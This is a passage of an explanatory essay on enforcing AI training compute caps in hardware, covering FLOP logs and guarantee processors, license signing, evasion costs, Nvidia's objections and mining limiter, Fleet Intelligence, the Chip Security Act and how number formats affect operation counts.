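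This objection is weak against an export-control license, because the regulator wants an unapproved owner to get no useful work from the chip. It is much stronger against a cap meant to enforce a treaty threshold, because the regulator would have to either stop many runs far too early or let some go far over the limit. Metering only tensor-active cycles, when the tensor cores are executing instructions, would avoid counting idle time but would still treat FP8 and FP16 alike.

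*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a firmware license that could grant a fixed amount of either FLOP or clock time, so the license format does not force a choice between them. Petrie expects that a later firmware update could replace his on-off control with a finer one. Such an update could change which counter the firmware reads, but it could not add a trustworthy operation counter to a chip built without one.

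## The case for counting from a separate processor beside the chip

An accelerator's design is a trade secret, so a government that distrusts the manufacturer can do little to check a counter inside the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would move the official record to the guarantee processor beside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne developed the idea in their 2024 interim report with Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

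A sealed enclosure would hold the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If sensors detected a break-in, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

The accelerator's own operation count would be one input to the record, and the guarantee processor could compare it with other evidence. Because the guarantee processor can be small and simple, its makers could publish the design without revealing how the accelerator works. Inspectors could then check scans of randomly chosen chips against the design.

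In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favor putting the guarantee processor in the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects an accelerator to the data center's network. Amazon already replaces the NICs in some Nvidia systems with its own, so the accelerator's designer might not have to build the new part. However, the NIC does not carry NVLink traffic, which travels over a faster connection between Nvidia chips in the same rack. Chips linked by NVLink would probably have to share an enclosure and a single operation count.

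### Counting one chip's work

Each guarantee processor needs an up-to-date count of the operations its accelerator has performed since it was last switched on. Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving this count from performance counters, the code the accelerator runs, or its power consumption.

Performance counters are the most direct source for the count. But the guarantee processor's count would be reliable only if the manufacturer built the counters correctly, the firmware does not alter them, and nobody changes the reading on its way out of the chip. Relying on the counters therefore brings back much of the dependence on a proprietary design that a separate processor is supposed to remove.

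The guarantee processor could count operations from the code by reading the kernels, the small programs sent to the accelerator. If a kernel multiplies two matrices of known size, the number of operations follows from the dimensions. The count is reliable only if the guarantee processor sees every kernel and the accelerator runs each one as written. The guarantee processor could check the second condition by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 multiprocessors on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would let it check about 0.5% of the work. It would have to read the accelerator's memory to do this, and they warn that a sophisticated owner might forge those readings if they travel through other components.

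An early outline of the project, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposed calculating a maximum FLOP count from the program before it runs. This is possible when the sequence of operations is fixed in advance, but harder for mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which parts of the network are used. For these models, the guarantee processor could log each operation as the accelerator performs it.

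Power consumption is hard to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, and it can be measured without trusting the accelerator's firmware. The guarantee processor would still have to rely on the sensor and on a formula for converting energy into operations. That formula would vary with the chip, the number format and the energy used to move data, so power is better suited to checking another count than to replacing it.

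### The FLOP log

A count for each chip does not show how much computation went into a model that thousands of chips trained together. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a FLOP log, which would travel with the data and list the work of every chip that could have influenced it:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session identifier for its accelerator and sets the count for that session to zero.
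3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, with a separate count for each source.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources missing from its own log. If both logs list a source, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running tally would reach 5,000:

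| Step | Single running tally | FLOP log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 FLOP | B has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

During training, chips exchange results continually, so the error would compound. If two chips kept swapping data and each added the other's tally to its own, both tallies would double with every swap, even if neither did any new work.

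Keeping the higher count prevents outdated entries from replacing newer ones. Suppose A performs another 500 FLOP while it waits for B. Its own entry is now 2,500, but the log that comes back from B still lists 2,000 for A. A keeps 2,500, and the total becomes 3,500.

If an accelerator keeps computing while it sends its output, the log at the front of the message may be out of date. The guarantee processor could add an allowance for this extra work and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeded it. The allowance would make the count slightly too high, but the error would not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest figure for each source instead of adding up successive figures.

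Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million sources would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. Such a log would add 3% to a one-gigabyte message, but it would double a 30-megabyte message. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of chips if necessary.

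The total in a log can be no more accurate than the local counts that go into it. It also omits the work of any chip that never sends its results to the others, such as one that generates training examples and discards them all as failures.

### Data from outside the cluster

The FLOP log doesn't have to keep a lifetime total for each chip, because restarting a chip erases the results of its earlier work along with the count. The owner could save those results elsewhere first, and the guarantee processor could attach a signed certificate containing their log. A training run could then resume from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with its history intact. This would matter in practice because large runs can be interrupted often. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s.

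An owner who wanted to hide the earlier work could discard the certificate and load the checkpoint as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose two defenses, both of which use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. In the first, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and certifies the hash of material that people produced. The second is a compulsory delay, in which the guarantee processor accepts the data only if an auditor or a public blockchain can show that the hash has existed for a minimum length of time.

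In Petrie and Aarne's example, the hardware halts any workload that reaches 10^26 FLOP, and outside data must be at least three months old. A developer could still reach 10^27 FLOP, but only in stages, waiting three months each time before loading the last checkpoint. They count ten restarts and at least 30 months. If the first stage needs no wait, there are nine waits between ten stages, or 27 months plus the time spent computing.

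A developer might instead divide the work among several clusters that run at the same time. Much shorter delays could prevent this, since the clusters would need to exchange results often. Petrie and Aarne think a few seconds might slow such a run significantly. The guarantee processor could impose the delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

A chatbot could not operate if every question had to wait three months. The guarantee processor could therefore admit small amounts of unexplained data immediately, provided that it recorded how much it admitted and prevented the data from accumulating. A user's question is usually a few kilobytes, while a checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, is about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Text written by an earlier model is harder to handle because it looks much like text written by people.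 If it arrived without a certificate, auditors would have to work out where it came from.

Developers might also want these certificates for commercial reasons. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, compares trustworthy claims about AI models to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had been driven.

### Changing the limit

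The FLOP limit and the counting rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so governments could revise them after the hardware was deployed. Each update would need signatures from a minimum number of approved parties, so that no government could impose a stricter limit alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working if its owner does not install an update about every three months.

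A guaranteed right to fall back on a basic set of rules would protect owners from increasingly restrictive updates, but nobody could force them to install a fix for a security flaw in those rules.

### What encryption would cost

An owner controls the cables between enclosures and could try to remove or alter a FLOP log on the way. The guarantee processors would therefore need to encrypt the data and authenticate it, so that the receiver could detect any change. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte with a standard method, AES-256 in GCM mode. They compare the total with an H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. For NVLink, which carries 900 gigabytes a second, the calculation is:

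900 billion × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

For the slower PCIe connection, which carries data toward the wider network at 128 gigabytes a second, the figure is about 0.5%. For encrypting all traffic to and from the accelerator's main memory, it would be about 11%. The overhead therefore depends on what the enclosure contains, because traffic to memory inside it does not need encryption, nor does traffic between chips that share an enclosure.

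As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1–2% acceptable ordinarily and 5% acceptable if regulations require it. By that standard, the PCIe traffic is affordable to encrypt but the memory traffic is not. Specialized circuits could reduce the cost. Another option is to authenticate only the FLOP logs and a random sample of the other traffic, but the data would no longer be confidential.

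These order-of-magnitude estimates cover only the arithmetic needed for encryption, not the time an accelerator spends waiting while another processor handles its data. Ansari describes the performance lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question that the published literature has not addressed. The estimates resolve only a small part of that question, and settling the rest would require a test on a working cluster.

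### A single point of failure

Ansari also objects that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip, but an attacker who defeats it controls everything the processor was guarding.

By breaking into one guarantee processor, a developer could escape the limit on an entire training run. The compromised processor would still have valid keys, so it could receive a checkpoint with a log of 10^26 FLOP and send it on with a log close to zero, which the other processors would accept as genuine. An 810-gigabyte checkpoint would take about eight seconds to send over a NIC that carries 100 gigabytes a second. An attack on a cap that counts each chip separately would free only the chip attacked.

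Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they describe a version for two rival groups of countries. Each group would build its own processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The groups could also build separate enclosures and put one inside the other. As an illustration, Petrie and Aarne say duplicating the hardware might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%.

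Other researchers doubt that rivals could agree to trust any such processor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey of methods for checking a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They propose instead recording hashes of all data entering and leaving a data center, using optical splitters that let each side check the other's equipment. Auditors could later demand the original data for a random sample of the hashes and check it against the work the developer had declared. With 3,200 samples, they would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who had misreported 0.1% of the records. This avoids having to trust one processor, but the equipment would not count operations or stop a chip to enforce a cap, and it would not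 directly prevent a secret training run inside the data center.

### What remains to be built

The 2024 interim report described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but they only sketch the FLOP log and report no test of it. Forzani's 2026 off-switch could do the halting, but it doesn't count operations.

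Petrie and Aarne set out a research program costing $10 million to $100 million:

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Verified record of each accelerator's operations | about 24 |
| Automated checks of that record | 14 or more |

These total 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the automated checks are ambitious, not including the work of combining the parts. A device that only counted FLOP could skip some of the third project by relying on performance counters, but this would require trusting the accelerator.

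*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that a compelling prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work. Petrie and Aarne think that deployment could take two to four years if the parts can easily be added to existing accelerators. If manufacturers have to build the parts into new chips, they expect those chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers planned for the second half of the decade.

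## The case against putting compute caps in chips

Operation meters, cycle licenses and guarantee processors all give someone other than the owner a way to slow or stop a chip. Nvidia, which would have to build many of these mechanisms, objects to this in principle. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch lets an outsider disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the company was under pressure from some US lawmakers, who wanted such controls, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that the chips already had them.

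Reber bases his argument on defense in depth, the security engineering principle that a system should have several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring it down. He thinks a hard-wired off-switch deliberately creates such a weakness. He accepts software that monitors a chip or helps repair it, as long as the customer knows about it and consents.

This argument applies only partly to compute caps. Proponents would tell buyers about the cap, and in several cases would publish the design, so it would not be a secret backdoor. A chip that halts at a preset total also needs no remote command. But the owner still could not switch the cap off.

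### When a needed chip stops

Nvidia GPUs are used in CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Banks and research laboratories also depend on them. A cap on all arithmetic would count these users' work toward the limit and could interrupt it, although none of them is training a dangerous model.

An ordinary mishap could halt a capped chip. Its allowance might run out sooner than the owner expected, or a renewal might arrive late. If a regulator renewed 100,000 licenses a month and 99.99% arrived on time, ten chips would still halt each month. An attacker could halt a whole data center by blocking its renewals. Storing licenses in advance would protect against delays, but it would also let an owner keep running chips for a while after the regulator refused to renew.

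Proponents reply that a cap could apply to only some chips. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, that exempts chips not designed or marketed for AI data centers. A cap with the same scope would exempt the chips in scanners and radar. It would still apply to a hospital or bank that rents an H100 in a data center, because the license is tied to the chip regardless of who rents it.

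RAND's plan would guarantee a minimum speed by letting an unlicensed GPU keep 1% of its performance. If a program's speed is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, a scan analysis that takes three seconds would then take five minutes. A radiologist might accept that delay for a routine scan, but a bank could not use a fraud check that slow while a customer waits to pay.

A higher minimum would help these users but weaken the cap. Even with a minimum of 1%, 100,000 throttled H100s could do as much arithmetic as 1,000 running at full speed. At 40% utilization, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten months, provided the throttle did not slow the connections between chips. With a minimum of 10%, it would take about one month. A regulator could offer the higher minimum only to owners of a few chips, but would then need reliable records of who owns which chips. The guarantee therefore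 works well for small, slow workloads, but larger workloads need a higher minimum, which makes a strict cap harder to maintain.

### Who signs the licenses

Reber compares a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This objection would hold even if the mechanism never failed. A regulator that renews licenses every month could refuse to renew one over a trade dispute or attach new conditions, and a company that relied on the chips would have little choice but to accept them.

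His historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys so that it could read messages when authorized. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government's access made users distrust it. The parallel with a compute cap is partial, because a cap that only counts operations and halts the chip does not expose the owner's data. But in both cases, an outsider holds a key to a device that somebody else owns.

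Proponents would divide that power among several signatories, as they would for rule changes on guarantee processors. If the parties disagree about a rule change, the old rules stay in force. If they disagree about a license renewal, the chip stops. Suppose that five governments each hold one key:

| Signatures required for a license | Governments needed to grant it | Governments needed to block it |
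|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures prevents one lenient government from approving everything, but it also lets any one government shut down any owner. Requiring three of five is a compromise. A thief who steals one key cannot issue licenses, but three governments that dislike an owner can still shut that owner down by refusing to sign.

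Cryptography can enforce how many signatures a license needs, but it cannot make the signatories treat an owner fairly. That would take a law or treaty that defined when they may refuse a license and gave the owner a way to appeal. A minimum speed that no signatory could lower would limit the damage in the meantime. A lifetime cap avoids the problem because the owner never has to ask for more, but the cap cannot be changed.

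### Buyers with other choices

In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Foreign manufacturers responded by developing "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. A former congressman who voted for the measure recounts this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and expects new chip controls to have the same result.

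*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland more recently reconsidered or abandoned purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about US control through its software. It also reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could track users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, but the suspicion alone was enough to cause trouble. CSIS expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as instruments of US policy.

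None of these cases isolates the effect of a control inside a chip. Cost also put buyers off the F-35, and the Chinese government had been promoting its own chipmakers for years. The former congressman points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But US rules were keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China at the time, so Huawei's growth is weak evidence on whether customers who could buy from either company would reject a capped chip. The satellite case is the most relevant because buyers there had a choice.

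Lost customers would also undermine the cap itself. Security blogger Chris Rohlf (2024) argues that a cap offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary will get its computing power elsewhere. That claim is too strong if the alternatives are slow or scarce. CSIS notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, so a rival would struggle to offer uncapped chips in quantity without TSMC's help. But CSIS also cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

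Proponents suggest compensating buyers and manufacturers. CNAS would offer market access, and Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department consider looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. Commerce could also waive the text's requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and enough foreign chips were available without them. The waiver would protect sales, but only by giving up the control once buyers could buy foreign chips without it.

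Narrowing the cap's scope doesn't help much either. Huizenga's version exempts chips in the United States, so it would restrict only foreign customers. A cap meant to limit the largest training runs would have to cover American developers as well. The objection would still apply to a cap that one country imposed alone, but an agreement among all the countries that make advanced chips would answer it by leaving no uncapped supplier.

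### One flaw in every chip

Rohlf compares hardware limits to digital rights management because both try to restrict what people can do with a device in their possession. The owner can study the device for as long as necessary, and may be able to share a successful attack with everyone who has the same model. Rohlf expects people to put far more effort into defeating an export control than they have ever put into unlocking iPhones. A government could extract the firmware and search it for errors, or steal the source code from the company that wrote it.

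The security of a compute cap depends heavily on whether an attacker must break each chip separately. Suppose finding a flaw in the firmware costs $5 million and using it costs almost nothing. Unlocking 100,000 chips would then cost about $50 each. If every chip instead required $5,000 of laboratory work, the total would be $500 million. Rohlf therefore wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. One way is to derive a different secret key for each chip from tiny variations in its manufacture, so that an attacker who extracts one key learns nothing about the others. This doesn't settle how well the keys and the stored operation count would withstand a physical attack.

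Unique keys do not help if all the chips run the same faulty code. Proponents respond by suggesting varied components, such as Petrie's mixed security blocks or three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. Majority voting among the processors addresses Nvidia's worry better, because one faulty processor could not unlock or halt the accelerator by itself.

Spreading a cap across thousands of separate blocks makes it harder to evade but increases the chance of an accidental stop. If any one of ten thousand blocks can stop a chip, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, about 1% of chips would stop each year, or roughly 1,000 in a cluster of 100,000. The failure rate is hypothetical, but the example shows how reliable each block would have to be.

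Compulsory updates would keep a known flaw from lasting indefinitely, but because every chip would get the same updates, one bad update could unlock or disable all of them. Testing updates on a few chips first would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has itself sold GPUs designed to slow down certain work. In early 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of its gaming cards, it released a card that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, while running games normally. Ethereum was then the main currency mined on GPUs. Nvidia extended the limit to other cards later that year.

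The first version of Nvidia's mining limit failed within weeks, when the company accidentally released a test driver that switched it off. Later cards had a revised limit, but independent programmers gradually found ways around it in software, and by spring 2022 miners could recover essentially all of the lost speed. That September, Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose, and Nvidia soon removed it in a driver update.

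This is the closest precedent for a compute cap among products that reached ordinary buyers, because the restriction was built in and many owners wanted to defeat it. It supports Rohlf's warning about attacks that work on every chip. The programmers did not need to open the hardware and had only a modest financial motive, and a government could spend far more. Nvidia's mistake also shows that a company can undo its own restriction with software that its chips accept.

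The mining limit is less similar to a compute cap technically. It had no license and kept no running total, so it did not need a reliable meter or memory. But it had to detect mining, and miners could try to disguise their programs, which would not help them against a cap on all work.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia offers a way to monitor chips without giving itself the power to stop them. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional software tool for data centers. A program on the server reads each chip's power draw, temperature, utilization and errors, and sends the readings to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and publishes its source code. For Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also checks signed measurements to confirm that a GPU is genuine and its configuration is unaltered.

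The software can also help locate a chip. According to TRT World, Nvidia developed a method that measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and servers at known locations. No message can travel faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server.

Nvidia has made the tool less optional over time. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in that region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the software so that US export officials could audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers some of these providers, and that the tool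 already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, and had disclosed no penalties for ignoring it.

In 2025, Reber defended monitoring as something that customers chose. Nvidia now accepts compulsory monitoring for some customers, but it still rejects a kill switch. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia says the service has no kill switch and cannot change how a GPU behaves.

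Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects utilization readings, which could support a rough estimate of how much work a chip has done. The readings would not be a secure meter, because the program that collects them runs on the owner's server and misses any work done while it is switched off. Fleet Intelligence is also not a compute cap, and Nvidia's description of it mentions no running total of operations or limit on use.

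### The Chip Security Act

Congress has also focused on where chips are. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The version Huizenga offered in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be separate from the chip. On-site inspections would qualify, as would location checks like Nvidia's or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips.

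The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account more plausible. But locating a chip requires neither an accurate operation count nor a way to halt the chip, so his account has no bearing on whether a compute cap is feasible.

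As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final defense bill with minimal changes. They had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on it.

Huizenga's version does not require an operation count or a cap. By its own terms, it does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A cap that slowed or stopped the chip would also be such a mechanism. This wording is weaker than a ban because it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged.

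The bill would allow stronger mechanisms later. Commerce would have two years to study them, including their cost, whether they would create new vulnerabilities, and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. It could then take up to two more years to require any it judged appropriate. If the bill became law in December 2026, those requirements might not arrive until December 2030. An operation counter that only reported its total would not hinder the chip, so the kill-switch clause would not obviously exclude it. But the initial requirement is a way to detect smuggling using techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law, and a count of operations does not reveal which country a chip is in.

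## How number formats change the size of an operation

Number formats are the first complication in defining an operation. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 8,192^3, or about 5.5 × 10^11, MACs, which makes 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP. That total is the same in every number format, but the load on the chip varies. At its peak rates, an H100 needs about 16 milliseconds for this multiplication in FP32 on its general-purpose cores and 0.6 milliseconds in FP8 on its tensor cores.

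A regulator could count the two jobs as equal because they do the same mathematics, or give a higher count to the one that uses more of the chip, and existing laws include both approaches.

### From 32 bits to eight

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. It has a sign, an exponent that sets how large or small the number can be, and a string of significant digits. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list the formats that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support. The main ones are below, with the nearest value to 2.6 that each can hold:

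| Format | Bits | Significant bits | Largest value | 2.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6000 |
| TF32 | 19 | 11 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.5996 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 65,504 | 2.5996 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.5938 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 448 | 2.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 3 | 57,344 | 2.5 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

TF32 keeps the range of FP32 but drops more than half of its significant bits so that tensor cores can multiply it faster. Programs still store each TF32 number in 32 bits, so it is unclear whether a count should treat it as a 19-bit or a 32-bit format. FP16 uses more of its 16 bits for precision, while BF16 uses more for range and matches the range of FP32. The two FP8 formats, E4M3 and E5M2, make the same trade-off with 8 bits. Their names give the number of bits in the exponent (E) and mantissa (M).

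A smaller input format shrinks the multiplication in a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), but usually not the addition. Tensor cores usually add up the products in FP32 because rounding errors would otherwise build up over thousands of additions. An FP4 MAC is therefore a tiny multiplication followed by a fairly large addition.

### FP4 and its scaling factors

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The numbers in a neural network vary far more than that, so the chip divides them into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the company's version, NVFP4, which uses blocks of 16 numbers.

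If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the scaling factor is 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05, and the chip stores 0.3 as 6. A value of 0.11 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2, so it is read back as 0.10. A value of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The scaling factor is an FP8 number, and a second factor in FP32 applies to the whole matrix. A competing format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scaling factors, which makes it less precise.

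Scaling factors complicate the count because they add both bits and arithmetic. Sixteen 4-bit numbers and one 8-bit factor take up 72 bits, so an NVFP4 number averages 4.5 bits, and an MXFP4 number 4.25. A tensor core multiplies and adds the numbers in a block, then multiplies the result by the scaling factors of both matrices. If this last step takes two multiplications, it adds two FLOP to every 16 MACs (32 FLOP). The 8,192 example would then contain about 6% more operations than the standard formula gives.

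### Weighting operations by bits

The US export-control measure, total processing performance, is the best-developed attempt to put formats on one scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it in a technical note:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of MACs per second, and the factor of two converts MACs to operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so multiplying an FP8 number by an FP4 number counts as eight bits. The bit length of the running sum does not matter. Integer and floating-point operations count the same. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second.

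If a chip supports several formats, BIS uses whichever gives the highest score. It also uses the rate for dense matrices, which leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. For an H100, the two most common training formats give the same result:

FP16: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

FP8: 1,978 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Adjusting performance measures for number format is an older idea than the rule. KPMG quotes the US definition of a supercomputer from October 2022, which set the threshold at 100 petaflops (quadrillion FLOP/s) in 64 bits or 200 in 32 bits, so halving the bits again doubled the threshold. An earlier US measure, composite theoretical performance, also took account of short number formats. The government replaced it in 2006 because it had fallen behind computer design and could not separate cheap commodity machines from specialized high-end ones, according to the Federal Register's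 *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

The same weighting works for a total: multiply the number of operations by the bit length. For the 8,192 example, that gives:

| Format | Operations | Bit-weighted total | Shortest time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 16 ms |
| TF32 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^13 (19 bits) or 3.5 × 10^13 (32 bits) | 2.2 ms |
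| FP16 or BF16 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.76 × 10^13 | 1.1 ms |
| FP8 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 8.8 × 10^12 | 0.56 ms |
| 8-bit integers | 1.1 × 10^12, none of them floating-point | 8.8 × 10^12 | 0.56 ms |
| FP4 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.4 × 10^12 | Not supported |

On the H100's tensor cores, switching the same operations to a narrower number format reduces the bit-weighted total and the running time by the same proportion, provided that TF32 counts as 32 bits. A bit-weighted cap on such a chip would therefore work much like a limit on hours at full speed.

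### Where bits and speed part ways

Operation time matches bit width on these chips because Nvidia designed them that way, not because arithmetic requires it. Multiplying two binary numbers by hand takes one step for every pair of significant digits, one digit from each number. By that measure, an FP16 multiplication takes 11 × 11 = 121 steps, BF16 takes 64, and E4M3 takes 16. BF16 would therefore be about half the work of FP16, although both have 16 bits and run at the same rate on an H100.

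The rule does not hold for the H100 outside its tensor cores. The chip's general-purpose cores reach about 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, for a score of roughly 2,100, less than a seventh of the tensor-core score. BIS can ignore this because it rates a chip by its highest-scoring format, but a running total has to assign a weight to every operation the chip performs, including the slow ones.

Newer chips depart from the pattern in their tensor cores as well. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the speed of each format on two Blackwell products, the GB200 and the GB300, relative to BF16. Multiplying each speed by the number of bits shows how the score changes:

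| Format | Speed on GB200 | Speed × bits | Speed on GB300 | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| FP8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| FP6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| FP4 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 24 |

FP6 runs no faster than FP8 on either chip, so it scores a quarter less. On the GB300, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8 with half the bits, so it scores 50% more. An hour of FP4 at full speed on a GB300 would use up 50% more of a bit-weighted allowance than an hour of BF16. BIS's rule of taking the highest score would also base the GB300's rating on FP4, which is a poor guide to the chip's speed for a customer who needs 16 bits.

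These are peak speeds, and measured speeds differ. When Pedersen and colleagues multiplied large matrices on a GB200, FP8 ran about 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 about 3.4 times as fast, compared with the nominal two and four. They attribute part of the shortfall to the handling of scaling factors. At those speeds, a second of NVFP4 work would add about 14% less to a bit-weighted total than a second of BF16 work. That error would be tolerable for most purposes, but the 50% jump on the GB300 is harder to accept, and a future chip could deviate more.

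### Several formats in one training run

Training a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, takes three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output, and the other two compute the gradients used to adjust the network's weights. All three can usually run in a small format. The master copy of the weights normally stays in FP32 because each adjustment is so small that a smaller format would round it away.

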